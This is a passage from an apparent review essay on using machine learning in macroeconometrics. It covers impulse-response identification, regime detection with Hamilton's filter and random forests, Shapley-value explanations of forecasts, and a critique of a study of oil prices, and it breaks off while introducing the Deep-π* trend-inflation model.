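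Sign restrictions assume only the directions of a shock's effects, often that a demand shock moves output and inflation the same way and a supply shock moves them in opposite ways. In the worked example, these signs allow every angle from 0° to 60°. A typical demand shock could raise inflation by between 0.5 and 1 point immediately, and by between 0.5 and 0.72 points a quarter later. More data would not narrow these ranges, which depend only on Π and Σ. Reporting a middle value, as is usual, adds an assumption. The median effect of the demand shock on growth is 0.87 points if every angle is equally likely, but 0.75 if every effect between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely.

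An outside instrument is a measured series that moves with one shock and with none of the others. Suppose an instrument has a covariance of 0.4 with the growth error and 0.1 with the inflation error. Both covariances come from that one shock, so it raises inflation by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 points for each point it raises growth. Together with Σ, this ratio determines the whole response. A typical shock immediately raises growth by 0.96 points and inflation by 0.24 points, and inflation is 0.34 points higher a quarter later. If both covariances are close to zero, small errors in them can make the ratio almost anything.

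For monetary policy, a common instrument is the jump in market interest rates just after a central bank's announcement. Markets have already priced in the decision they expected, so the jump measures the surprise. It is not a clean measure if the announcement also reveals that the bank is more worried about the economy than investors had thought. *The impact of macroeconomic and monetary policy shocks on the default risk* (2024), a study of companies in the four largest euro area countries, takes policy surprises of this kind from earlier research, along with supply and demand shocks based on sign restrictions.

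A researcher can study one shock without identifying the others. *Algorithm-Driven SVARs* (2026) identifies only the monetary policy shock. After a surprise tightening, interest rates on corporate bonds, mortgages and short-term business credit rise relative to safe rates, while output and prices fall.

### Impulse responses from a VAR made of trees

Pokou and colleagues conclude that only the econometric approach provides interpretable impulse responses. In their comparison of methods, they rate the economic interpretability of Gaussian process regression as "none". Forecasts alone do not identify shocks, whether they come from a learner or a VAR. The question is whether a learner can produce impulse responses once it has an identifying assumption too.

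Pfarrhofer and Stelzer show that it can. They replace the linear equations of a VAR with unknown functions, one per variable, and estimate each with Bayesian additive regression trees. This method adds up many small decision trees (250 per equation here) and uses prior assumptions to keep each one small. Gaussian processes would work in the same framework. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the functions and the covariance matrix Σ of the errors.
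2. Use an ordering, sign restrictions or an instrument to work out from Σ what the shock does on arrival, exactly as in an SVAR.
3. Start from a quarter in the data and simulate many possible futures, once with the shock's immediate effect added and once without it.
4. Average the difference between the two sets of futures, and repeat for every quarter in the data.

The simulations are necessary because future errors no longer cancel out. If next year's output includes the square of this year's error, an error of +1 or −1 adds 1 to output, while the average error of zero adds nothing. Economists call the simulated response a generalized impulse response, a term from a 1996 paper by Gary Koop, Hashem Pesaran and Simon Potter. Their original version did not generally isolate a shock with an economic meaning.

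Pfarrhofer and Stelzer applied the method to quarterly US data from the mid-1970s to 2023. Small financial shocks had roughly symmetric effects, but a three-standard-deviation tightening reduced employment by almost twice as much as an easing of the same size raised it. The Federal Reserve changed its interest rate much more after the tightening. A linear SVAR could not have found this asymmetry, because it makes the responses to a tightening and an easing of the same size mirror images. In this respect, the black box gave more informative impulse responses than the structural model it replaced.

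The shocks still got their economic meaning from the ordering of the variables, and the trees were used only to model how the effects developed afterwards. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer also assume that a shock's immediate effect is proportional to its size and the same in every period, so any asymmetry can appear only from the next quarter on.

Some useful questions need no identifying assumption. Using data up to 2017, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer asked what would probably happen if an index of US financial conditions tightened sharply in early 2018. In the worst 5% of cases, predicted growth was about −5% for moderate stress, −10% for stress comparable to the 2008 crisis and −20% for an extreme case. This predicts what usually accompanies tight conditions, whatever caused them, but does not give the effect of tightening them on purpose. Similarly, in the worked example, if growth comes in one point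 higher than forecast, we should expect inflation to be half a point higher both this quarter and next. The figures are the same with growth ordered first, because using a recursive ordering always means treating the ordinary prediction from its first variable as a causal effect.

### When the learner also chooses the shocks

Pfarrhofer and Stelzer keep the errors separate from the learned functions, so the only ambiguity is the familiar choice of rotation. Gouriéroux and Lee consider a more general model,

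yₜ = g(yₜ₋₁, εₜ)

in which the learner also has to discover how the shocks enter. With one variable, and if g increases with the shock, the data determine g. With two or more they do not, and the ambiguity is far larger than in a linear VAR, because the rotation can now depend on the size of the shock.

In the worked example, we can redefine the growth-first shocks by rotating each pair through 0.2 radians (about 11°) for every unit of the pair's size. The new shocks have exactly the same normal distribution as the old ones, and the model gives the same forecasts. Under the old definition, growth shocks of size 1 and 3 immediately raise inflation by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Under the new one, with the other shock at zero, a growth shock of size 1 raises inflation by 0.32 points and one of size 3 lowers it by 0.23. Two models can therefore have identical forecast distributions even though a large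 shock raises inflation in one and lowers it in the other.

Gouriéroux and Lee add that a training algorithm's choice among these versions generally depends on its starting values, so retraining the same network from another starting point could give the same forecasts but different impulse responses. They show that the data do determine one kind of response, the "pseudo" response, which changes the observed variables by a chosen amount and traces the resulting forecasts. However, it doesn't identify the economic event that would have caused that change.

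Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by making the same kinds of assumptions as in SVARs. Gouriéroux and Lee list zero and sign restrictions, historical records of policy decisions, and long-run restrictions, such as the assumption that only technology affects labour productivity in the long run.

### Local projections with learners

A local projection estimates impulse responses without modelling the whole economy. For each horizon h, the researcher regresses the outcome h periods later on today's shock and some control variables, and the coefficient on the shock is the impulse response at that horizon. In the worked example, regressing next quarter's inflation on the growth-first shock would give 0.5 in a large sample, the same as the VAR.

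A machine learning method can replace the regression. In conference slides, Ballinari and Wehrli (2026) write the response as the difference between the expected outcomes with and without a policy decision, averaged over economic conditions. Any machine learning method can estimate both expected outcomes. Mumtaz and Piffer (2022), in *Impulse response estimation via flexible local projections*, use Bayesian trees and find that government budget shocks affect output more in recessions than in expansions, but only when the shock is contractionary.

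Random forests, which economists usually call black boxes, can also show how a shock's effect differs between firms. Paranhos (2024), in *How do firms’ financial conditions influence the transmission of monetary policy?*, used them to estimate how US companies change their investment after a monetary policy shock, without assuming any particular link between a firm's finances and its response. The estimates suggest that monetary policy affects firms differently once their risk passes a threshold.

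David, Giacomini and colleagues (2026), in *Causal State-Dependent Local Projections*, note that Paranhos takes the identification of these responses as given, and set out conditions under which it holds. A shock that is unrelated to everything else is not enough to show how its effect varies with the condition of a firm or an economy. It is sufficient that the outcome is proportional to the shock, by a factor that may depend on the earlier condition, and that the shock does not change how effects carry over from one period to the next.

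That requirement can easily fail for a whole economy. Suppose 40% of a fall in growth carries over to the next quarter in an expansion and 80% does in a recession. A shock of −1 that leaves the economy in an expansion lowers growth next quarter by 0.4 points. A shock of −3 that pushes it into recession lowers growth by 2.4 points, twice what proportionality would imply, so no single figure for "the effect in expansions" describes both shocks. An interest-rate decision is less likely to change how each firm's investment develops, so David and colleagues consider their condition more plausible for data on many firms.

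Even where the condition holds, the form of the regression matters. The standard method assumes that the effect rises or falls in a straight line with a firm characteristic such as default risk. If medium-risk firms respond most and the effect falls off equally on both sides, the fitted line is flat and risk appears not to matter. Ottonello and Winberry (2018), in *Financial Heterogeneity and the Investment Channel of Monetary Policy*, concluded that firms with low default risk respond most. David and colleagues revisited this work with a flexible curve and found the largest responses near the average level of risk. In their estimates, differences in firms' finances raise the immediate response of total investment about ten times as much as the straight-line version implies.

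Gonçalves, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Local Projections*, handle the harder case where the effect need not be proportional to the shock. They learn the expected outcome as a function of past data and the variable that receives the shock. They raise that variable by the size of the shock in every period and average the change in the prediction. A correction, based on how likely the higher values were, removes the first-order effect of errors in the learned function. The estimate is right in large samples if either the learned function or the correction is right.

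Their simulations used samples of 250 to 2,000 observations, and even the smallest equals about 21 years of monthly data. The usual state-dependent local projection understated the response in both expansions and recessions, and larger samples did not fix this. Its confidence intervals became less reliable as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The new method had less bias at every horizon, although the usual one sometimes had a lower RMSE at long horizons.

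Gonçalves and colleagues applied the method to US data from January 1974 to spring 2026. A 1% rise in gasoline prices added about 0.05 percentage points to that month's inflation, and the effect was close to zero two months later. A linear local projection gave nearly the same estimates. For car sales, however, the linear projection implied that higher gasoline prices raise sales for about three months, which makes little economic sense. The new method showed no significant change at first and then a lasting decline. After a year, the linear estimate of the decline was 28% as large as the new method's.

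These results depend on the assumption that gasoline prices do not respond to inflation or car sales within the same month. If they do, the method needs an instrument, just as an SVAR would. The researchers used a simple learner, a polynomial of at most second degree, because their samples were short. A random forest or a neural network would have been harder to fit well with so little data.

### The impulse responses in the oil study

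Pokou and colleagues present impulse responses as the main advantage of the structural models over the machine learning models. They identify the shocks by ordering the variables: the 10-year US bond yield, consumer sentiment, policy uncertainty, industrial production, the dollar–euro rate, the electricity price and Brent crude. This ordering of seven variables requires 21 assumptions that one variable does not react to another within the same month.

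Several of these assumptions are hard to believe. Putting the yield first assumes that bond traders take at least a month to react to news about output, uncertainty or oil. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer put fast-moving financial variables last so that they can react to news within the same period. Putting Brent last assumes that an oil shock cannot change policy uncertainty or the exchange rate until the following month. When a war raises oil prices and uncertainty together, the model therefore attributes the common movement to uncertainty.

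Pokou and colleagues call a surprise in the 10-year yield a monetary policy shock. But central banks usually set very short-term rates, and long-term yields also move with expected growth, expected inflation and demand for safe assets. The shock briefly raised the Brent price. They say this is because investors read higher yields as a sign of a strong economy. A simpler explanation is that good news about growth raised both, and the variable ordering caused the news to be counted as a policy shock. Bad news can also move both, as in March 2020, when the pandemic cut the yield and the Brent price by more than 40% each. That month alone adds about 0.11 to the correlation between the monthly changes in the two series, nearly twice the correlation's standard error. The response later turned negative in some cases, which Pokou and colleagues attribute to tighter financial conditions. Because they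 can explain a response of either sign, the responses do not test the theory.

The dollar–euro results have a more basic problem. The series averages 1.19 and ranges from 0.85 to 1.58, so it measures dollars per euro, and a rise means a weaker dollar. Pokou and colleagues report that exchange-rate shocks lower Brent and explain that a stronger dollar makes oil more expensive for foreign buyers. But if the shock is a rise in the series, the dollar has weakened, and by their own argument Brent should rise. When they discuss the time-varying model, they describe the same shock as a depreciation, again with a fall in Brent. One of the two descriptions must be wrong, and a reader cannot use either to learn how the dollar affects oil.

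They also conclude that negative shocks have stronger effects than positive ones. The impulse responses of an SVAR with constant coefficients cannot show this, because they are symmetric by construction. Testing this would require a nonlinear model, such as Pfarrhofer and Stelzer's trees.

Pokou and colleagues report no uncertainty bands for any of the responses, and the chart legends list only the response and a line for no effect. With 289 monthly changes, the standard error of Brent's same-month response to another shock is roughly 1/√289, or 6% of a typical surprise in Brent. If a typical surprise is about 10%, a response smaller than roughly 1.2% (two standard errors) could be due to chance. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer show bands around their estimates, as do Gonçalves and colleagues.

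This matters most for the time-varying results, which compare an early, a middle and a late period. Pokou and colleagues report that uncertainty became more important for oil over time and industrial production less important. If each period's estimate draws on about a third of the sample, the estimates for two periods would have to differ by around 3 percentage points to distinguish a change from noise. The comparison also requires a shock of the same size in each period, since a typical shock is larger in turbulent times.

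A quick check would show how much the ordering matters. The response to any one shock depends only on which variables are ordered before the shocked variable, so with seven variables there are 2⁶ = 64 versions of each response, which a computer could calculate in seconds. If Brent fell after an uncertainty shock in all 64, that finding would not depend on the ordering, although it could still depend on the assumption that one of the orderings is right.

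The model's dynamics are also in doubt. A test by Pokou and colleagues shows that the VAR's errors are still correlated over time (p < 0.0001), so one lag does not capture how the variables develop after a shock. Their hybrids exploit this by having a learner predict the next error from past ones. A shock this month changes this month's error, so it also changes the learner's prediction for next month. The hybrid's own response one month after the shock is therefore

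linear model's response + change in the learner's prediction

If the Gaussian process improved the forecasts as much as the published RMSEs imply, the second term is large, and the linear model's responses omit it. Pokou and colleagues could have computed the full response for their most accurate model by running it twice, with and without the shock, but they report only the linear part.

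## Regime diagnostics: detecting when the economy has changed

An impulse response estimated on 1990s data is a poor guide to policy today if the economy has changed since. Pokou and colleagues list regime shifts, alongside impulse responses, among the things only econometric models provide. Economists use the word "regime" for at least three kinds of change, and each leads to a different forecast.

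In a switching model, the economy moves back and forth between a few states, such as expansion and recession. Song and Woźniak (2021), in *Markov Switching*, trace the method to Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt's 1973 work and to Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). Hamilton applied it to postwar US output and estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers output by about 3%. In a drifting model, such as Primiceri's, the coefficients change a little every quarter and need never return to earlier values. In a break model, a relationship changes on one date and then holds until the next break, as might happen when a country adopts an inflation target.

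Suppose a one-point rise in wage growth used to add 0.2 points to inflation and now adds 0.5. A forecaster with a switching model weights the two figures by the probability of each state and allows for a return to 0.2. One with a drifting model uses 0.5 and a margin of error that widens with the horizon. One with a break model uses 0.5 and drops the data from before the break. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, objects that treating breaks as fixed gives forecasters no clear way to allow for the next one and ignores that recessions recur.

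### One step of Hamilton's filter

Nobody observes the state of the economy directly, so Hamilton's filter calculates the probability of each state from the data, one quarter at a time. Suppose quarterly growth is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1% in expansions and −0.5% in recessions. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.9, and a recession with probability 0.75. Last quarter the probability of recession was 10%, and growth this quarter is −1%.

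The calculation starts with the probability of recession this quarter before anyone sees the new figure. Either a recession continued or an expansion ended:

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.165

The likelihood of a reading y in a state with mean m is proportional to exp(−(y − m)²/2). For a reading of −1, this is 0.882 in a recession and 0.135 in an expansion. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces:

(0.165 × 0.882) / (0.165 × 0.882 + 0.835 × 0.135) = 0.56

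One bad quarter has raised the probability of recession from 10% to about 56%, and the next update starts from that figure. Another reading of −1% would raise it to 85%, while a reading of +1% would lower it to 22%.

The denominator measures how likely the new figure was under the model. An economist estimates the means, the variance and the two persistence probabilities by choosing the values that maximize the product of these denominators over the whole sample. Hamilton did this using only US GDP and got results close to those implied by the official recession dates, which a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research sets. By those dates, growth averages 4.5% a year in expansions, and 95% of expansion quarters are followed by another.

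### What a point forecast leaves out

With the probability of recession at 56%, the same model forecasts growth of 1.7% over the next four quarters, compared with 2.3% in an average year. This forecast is a weighted average of two quite different cases, 2.9% if the economy is still expanding and 0.7% if it is in recession. A policymaker who saw only the average might conclude that the economy was slowing a little. A central bank that saw both cases and their probabilities might cut interest rates as insurance against a recession, even though the average forecast alone would not justify a cut. It would also know that recessions in this model last four quarters on average (1/0.25), which matters because rate cuts take time to work.

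Hamilton publishes a live version of this calculation for the United States, the *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index*, which put the probability of recession at 7% for the first quarter of 2026. Historically, a reading above 67% has been a reliable sign that a recession has begun, and a later reading below 33% that it has ended. By that rule, the 56% in the example would not be enough to declare a recession. One aim of the index is to give a purely objective summary of the data, according to *Good news from the GDP report* on Econbrowser, the blog Hamilton writes with Menzie Chinn.

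### Hindsight and the number of regimes

The 56% probability uses only data up to that quarter. A quarter later, an economist can recalculate the probability for the same quarter using the new data. If growth is −1% again, the probability rises to 81%, and if growth recovers to +1%, it falls to 41%. Economists call these revised figures smoothed probabilities. Smoothed probabilities that use the full sample can make past recessions look easier to recognise than they were at the time.

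Hamilton calculates his index for each quarter after the next quarter's GDP data arrive, and he never revises it afterwards. US output fell slightly in the first quarter of 2025, but the calculation for that quarter also included the rebound in the second, and the index was only 11.7%. Using the extra data delays the index, and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 30 July, four months after the quarter ended. Recessions are still dated in hindsight. According to *Dates of U.S. recessions as inferred by GDP-based recession indicator*, once the index passes 67%, the start of the recession is the first earlier quarter whose recession probability, recalculated with all the data then available, exceeds 50%.

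Economists must also choose the number of regimes. They would normally decide whether a second regime is necessary by comparing how well models with one and two regimes fit. But if there is really only one regime, the probabilities of moving between two have no true value to estimate, and the standard test gives misleading results. Hamilton (2016) describes several replacements, some difficult to apply. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha allowed up to ten regimes in a 2006 study, and other researchers have used thousands by restricting how the parameters vary. Hamilton's original estimates were also sensitive to the sample. With more years of data, the likelihood no longer has even a local peak near them, and a model with three regimes is more robust.

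### Changing coefficients or changing volatility

An economist can also mistake an increase in noise for a change in the relationship between variables. Suppose an economist estimates the effect of one variable on another from 40 quarters of data, and both the explanatory variable and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the estimate is 1/√40, or about 0.16. If the noise triples in a turbulent decade, the standard error rises to about 0.47, and the estimate could easily move by that much by chance. An economist who assumes that the noise never changed will treat this as a move of three standard errors and conclude that the relationship has changed.

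This problem was central to a dispute about US inflation, which was high in the 1970s and low after the mid-1980s. One explanation is that the Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation, which would change the coefficients of a VAR. Another is that the shocks became smaller. Sims and Zha (2006) estimated versions of an SVAR in which different parts could switch. In the best-fitting version, only the size of the shocks changed. Among the versions with changing coefficients, the best-fitting one changed only the Federal Reserve's policy rule, and those changes were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation.

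Others disagreed. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent had already published a model in 2005 in which both coefficients and volatility drift, and they still found that inflation persistence rose in the 1970s and fell afterwards. They also found that most standard tests for changing coefficients had little power to detect such drift. Luca Benati and Paolo Surico showed in 2009 that the opposite mistake is possible. They simulated a DSGE model in which only monetary policy changed, but when they estimated VARs on the simulated data, the change appeared to come from smaller shocks. This can happen because a VAR's errors include the central bank's response within the quarter, so a stronger response makes the errors smaller even if the underlying shocks are the same size.

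Baele, Bekaert and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic Regimes*, allowed separate regimes for monetary policy and for shocks, and used surveys of expected inflation and output to help tell them apart. They found that policy accommodated inflation before 1980 and mostly fought it afterwards. This supports the view that policy changed. A model that allowed only policy or only shocks to change could not have weighed the two explanations. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, complains that economists fit switching, break and drift models separately to the same data, so that "methods often detect what they are designed to detect".

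### Whether regimes improve forecasts

Knowing the regime improves a forecast only slightly. In the worked example, even a forecaster who knew for certain which state the economy was in last quarter would have an RMSE only 4% below that of the best linear forecast from past growth. Most of the error comes from noise within each state, and the state may change before the next quarter. The filter gives only a probability of each state, so its gain is smaller still. Similarly, *Business-Cycle Analysis With a Markov-Switching Model* (Goodwin, 1993) applied Hamilton's model to eight developed economies and found only marginal improvements over linear autoregressions.

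Regimes could also help a forecaster choose between models. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, a Canadian study from July 2026, tested six models of monthly inflation that used only past inflation and unemployment. They included ARIMA (a linear model of inflation's own past), a VAR, a random forest, the gradient boosting program XGBoost and two neural networks. The data run from January 2012 to April 2026, and the test begins in September 2020. The table shows the model with the lowest RMSE in each period and at each horizon:

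| Period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (to December 2020) | ARIMA | Too few months | Too few months | Too few months |
| Inflation surge (January 2021–June 2023) | ARIMA | ARIMA | XGBoost | XGBoost |
| Disinflation (from July 2023) | ARIMA | Random forest | Random forest | Random forest |
| All test months | ARIMA (0.49) | ARIMA (1.09) | XGBoost (1.29) | XGBoost (0.94) |

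The horizon matters more than the regime here. ARIMA is most accurate at one month in every period, and tree-based models are most accurate at six and twelve months in both periods with enough data. The best kind of model changes between periods only at three months. The samples are also very small. The pandemic result, in which ARIMA's RMSE was 0.236 and XGBoost's 0.243, rests on at most four months. The whole test has 57 months, or 45 for the twelve-month forecasts, which overlap so much that they contain fewer than four independent years. Agyekum also dated the periods in hindsight. In January 2021, no forecaster could have known that a 30-month surge was beginning and switched models accordingly.

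The results at longer horizons need some caution for other reasons. At three months, ARIMA has a lower RMSE than XGBoost, but XGBoost is significantly more accurate by the Diebold–Mariano test. Both results can be right only if they cover different months. At twelve months the test for XGBoost is undefined, which Agyekum attributes to a variance close to zero. A negative variance estimate is a more likely cause, because the forecasts overlap and the sample is short. XGBoost's error also falls from 1.29 at six months to 0.94 at twelve, while ARIMA's rises from 1.78 to 3.32. The different test months may explain part of this. The training data for the twelve-month forecasts may also have included outcomes from after the forecast date.

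Agyekum also looked for breaks with two methods, which gave different results. PELT divides a series into segments and adds a break whenever the improvement in fit exceeds a fixed penalty. It found breaks in unemployment in May 2017 and January 2024, and in inflation in February 2021 and January 2024. The CUSUM test adds up a model's successive forecast errors, which roughly cancel if the relationship is stable, keeping the sum inside a band. This test found no instability in either series (p = 0.67 and 0.28). Neither method marked 2020 as a break, although Canadian unemployment reached 14.3% that year. Break dates therefore depend heavily on the method, and two of Agyekum's four periods begin at dates that no test selected.

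### A random forest with changing coefficients

A learner can report regimes too. Goulet Coulombe's Macroeconomic Random Forest applies the trees to the coefficients of a small linear equation:

yₜ = Xₜβₜ + εₜ,  βₜ = F(Sₜ)

X holds the few variables whose effects the economist wants to measure, S holds a large set of indicators and the calendar date, and F is the forest. Each tree divides the past quarters into groups according to the variables in S, using the divisions that leave the smallest errors. It then fits a small regression of y on X in each group instead of taking the average outcome, with a little weight on neighbouring quarters to keep the coefficients from changing abruptly. Averaging over many trees gives every quarter its own coefficients, and the differences between trees give a margin of error.

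The forest can represent all three kinds of regime change, so the economist does not have to choose between them beforehand. A split on an indicator such as employment growth produces switching, a split on the date produces a break, and many small splits on the date produce drift. In a regression with drifting coefficients, which is also a Gaussian process, the similarity of two sets of coefficients depends only on how close they are in time. The forest can also use economic conditions, so it can group 2008 with 1981.

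Goulet Coulombe tested the forest on five quarterly US series from 2003 to 2014, at horizons of one to eight quarters. For unemployment, the best version used two common factors, one for current activity and one for forward-looking indicators such as building permits and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. Its RMSE was 25% to 30% below that of an autoregression, and it forecast the sharp 2008 rise one quarter ahead. Older threshold models, which switch regimes when the series itself crosses a cutoff, did worse than the forest on average.

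The forecast worked because the weight on the forward-looking factor nearly doubled around recessions, including in 2008, which was not in the training data. A regression with constant coefficients averages the two situations, so it gives these indicators too much weight in calm times and too little before a recession. Goulet Coulombe also estimated the same equation with coefficients that follow a random walk, and these barely moved. Random-walk coefficients can follow slow change, but not quick switches that recur.

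The forest's regimes are also fairly easy to read. Goulet Coulombe fitted a single small tree to the path of each coefficient. In the unemployment equation, most of the variation in the constant term depended on whether private-sector employment was above or below a cutoff, which roughly separates recessions from expansions. The forest's coefficients up to mid-2007 were also nearly the same whether the data ended then or in 2014. The random-walk estimates changed more, especially near the end of the shorter sample, where a forecast has to start.

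A method this flexible might find regimes that do not exist. But in simulations where the true coefficients never changed, the forest's RMSE was typically less than 10% above that of a forecaster who knew the true process. The test on real data is less conclusive, because 2003 to 2014 contains only one recession, and some of the same leading indicators gave false signals after 2021. The coefficients describe how the indicators predict unemployment, not what causes it. Goulet Coulombe explains how to extend the forest to a VAR, and an economist could then add an identifying assumption to get impulse responses for each quarter.

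The forest is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only econometric models can reveal regime shifts. The machine learning models that Pokou and colleagues tested work only on a linear model's errors, so they have no economically meaningful coefficients.

### The regimes in the oil study

Pokou and colleagues support their own regimes with CUSUM tests on the seven equations of their VAR. They describe instability in the equations for the bond yield, policy uncertainty and Brent, and link it to events such as the 2014 fall in oil prices and the pandemic, but they show the results only as plots, without test statistics or p-values.

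Even a clear CUSUM result would be weak evidence that shocks now affect oil prices differently. If the true effect of one variable on Brent is 0.5 and the model uses 0.2, the error is 0.3 times that variable. All the variables in the study are monthly changes that average close to zero, so these errors roughly cancel in the sum. The test therefore mainly detects a change in the average growth of a series. The lower errors of the TVP-SVAR on six of the seven series are better evidence that the coefficients changed, although they cover only 29 months.

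Pokou and colleagues also call the early, middle and late periods of their impulse responses regimes. They link the later two to the financial crisis and the pandemic but give no dates for any of them. Their model did not detect these periods, because a TVP-SVAR has no separate regimes, only coefficients that change a little every month. Over 100 months, a random walk typically moves ten times as far as it does in one month, so the responses at any three distant dates will differ even without a sudden change.

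Dividing the sample into consecutive periods also cannot represent a regime that recurs. Pokou and colleagues attribute the growing effect of uncertainty on oil prices to a lasting shift towards financial influences on the oil market. But if uncertainty matters more in every crisis, then 2008 and 2020 belong to one regime and the calm years between them to another. The two explanations give opposite forecasts for a quiet year, and Pokou and colleagues could have compared them using a switching model or Goulet Coulombe's forest.

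Pokou and colleagues interpret the Clayton part of the mixed copula as crisis behaviour and the Frank part as normal times. But the weights on the two parts are the same in every month, so they describe the mixture of patterns over the whole sample, and a policymaker cannot use them to tell whether the oil market is in a crisis now.

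## Explaining a learner afterwards and building economics into it

Central banks have tried two ways to explain a flexible learner's forecasts. One is to train the learner as usual and then calculate how much each input contributed to a forecast. The other is to restrict the learner before training so that its parts correspond to economic quantities such as demand or expected inflation.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

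The usual tool for explaining a forecast after training is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the forecast and a baseline forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts inflation from the tightness of the labour market (T) and the rise in energy prices (E), both measured from their usual levels:

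forecast = 2 + 0.5T + 0.3E + 0.2TE

If tightness (T) is 2 and energy (E) is 3, the forecast is 5.1%, which is 3.1 points above the 2% baseline. Adding tightness first raises the forecast from 2% to 3%, or 1 point. Adding it after energy raises the forecast from 2.9% to 5.1%, or 2.2 points. The Shapley value of tightness is the average of these two increases, 1.6 points. For energy it is the average of 0.9 and 2.1, or 1.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 3.1. Each input gets half of the 1.2 points that come from their interaction, a rule that *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates with the simpler function x + xy.

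With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could enter. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so software usually approximates the average. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, calls SHAP the gold standard in economics because the contributions always add up and an input with no effect on the model gets zero.

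In a linear regression, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its average. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) builds on this link by regressing the actual outcomes on a learner's Shapley values to test its inputs for statistical significance. If the learner is a linear model, this regression reproduces it.

The 1.6 points describe the formula and are easy to misread. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published papers, including the claim that one more unit of an input would change the prediction by that input's Shapley value. In the example, one more unit of tightness raises the forecast by 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points, not 1.6. The 1.6 points also don't show that tightness caused any inflation, since strong demand may have caused both. A causal interpretation requires a separate causal model.

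The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack in the economy, such as unemployment. Agyekum plots the Shapley values of past unemployment in Canadian inflation forecasts and treats the pattern as a data-driven analogue of the curve. But strong demand lowers unemployment and raises inflation, while an energy shock can raise both. The plotted pattern mixes both kinds of episode in whatever proportion they occurred in the sample.

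An input can also have a large effect on the forecasts while making them less accurate. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) therefore uses the reduction in forecast error as the payoff, so a group of inputs that does this gets a negative value. Its groups come from data on individual prices, such as the share of prices that did not change, which matters in theories of how firms set prices. *Forecasting in the Fog* calculates Shapley values only for months not used to train the model, because an input can look important when the model has merely fitted noise.

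### Indicators that move together

Economic indicators are highly correlated, which makes Shapley values unstable. If vacancies (V) and wage growth (W), measured on a common scale, have been equal in every month, models that forecast 0.8V, 0.8W and 0.4V + 0.4W make identical predictions. Shapley values attribute the forecast to vacancies alone in the first model, to wage growth alone in the second and to both equally in the third. Retraining a network from a different starting point can move it from one of these models to another.

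*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two correlated inputs play symmetric roles, any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other, which is Breiman's Rashomon effect again. No ranking of the inputs can at once reflect what each model relies on, stay the same across equally good models and order every pair. Adding the attributions of correlated inputs together helps, because the total for vacancies and wages is the same in all three models.

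Correlation between inputs also makes it unclear what leaving one out should mean. For example, a model's forecast might equal V and ignore W, where both inputs have mean zero, the same variance and a current value of 2, and their correlation is 0.9. If the calculation replaces a missing input with its expected value given the other, W alone produces a forecast of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. W's Shapley value is then the average of 1.8 (entering first) and 0 (entering second), or 0.9, although the model never uses W. If the calculation instead fills in V without regard to W, W's Shapley value is zero.

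*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the version that gives zero, arguing that attribution is about what happens when someone sets an input to a value. But this version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that seldom or never occur, such as record vacancies with no wage growth. Changing the version does not remove the instability either. In tests reported in *The Attribution Impossibility*, different versions became stable at the same point, once the true effects of the two inputs were far enough apart.

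### Tests against a known answer

With simulated data, researchers know the true relationship and can check an explanation against it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a case in which a variable helps a prediction without affecting the outcome. An economic equivalent would be a model that estimates underlying inflation by subtracting an energy shock from the headline rate. If headline inflation is 5% and energy accounts for 3 points of it, the model correctly gives 2%. Against a baseline of 2% headline inflation and no energy shock, the explanation assigns +3 points to headline inflation and −3 to energy. A reader might conclude that higher energy prices lower underlying inflation, when they have no effect on it. In another dataset, an identical chart could reflect a real negative effect.

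*Causal SHAP* (2025) compares standard SHAP with a version that first uses statistical tests to infer which variables cause which. On simulated data with a known causal structure, standard SHAP credited variables that were merely correlated with the outcome, and the causal version came closer to the truth. The causal version is only as good as the causal structure it starts from, which acts as an identifying assumption.

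*Beyond Additivity* (2025) simulates regressions in which every relevant variable has the same coefficient, and divides the R², rather than the forecast, among the variables. Correlated and irrelevant variables substantially undermined the assumption that the variables' contributions can be added together. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) calculates the correct values directly from the simulated process. It notes that an explanation can be faithful to a model and still differ from those values, because the model may have learned something else.

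Even a variable's true importance depends on how importance is defined. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calculates four kinds of true importance for the same simulated data. A proxy that is correlated with a real driver but adds no information beyond it has no importance once the driver is known, yet it can predict the outcome quite well by itself. An economist looking for causes would rank it lower than one looking for early warnings.

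### Deep-π*, a network inside a model of trend inflation

A standard model such as UC-SV estimates the trend in inflation but attributes its movements to random shocks, so it cannot tell a policymaker why the trend rose. Montes-Galdón, an economist at the ECB, replaces the random shocks in Deep-π* with a neural network. The model has two equations:

πₜ = φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φ₁₂πₜ₋₁₂ + (1 − φ₁ − … − φ₁₂)π*ₜ + error

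π*ₜ = 0.995π*ₜ₋₁ + 0.005τₜ

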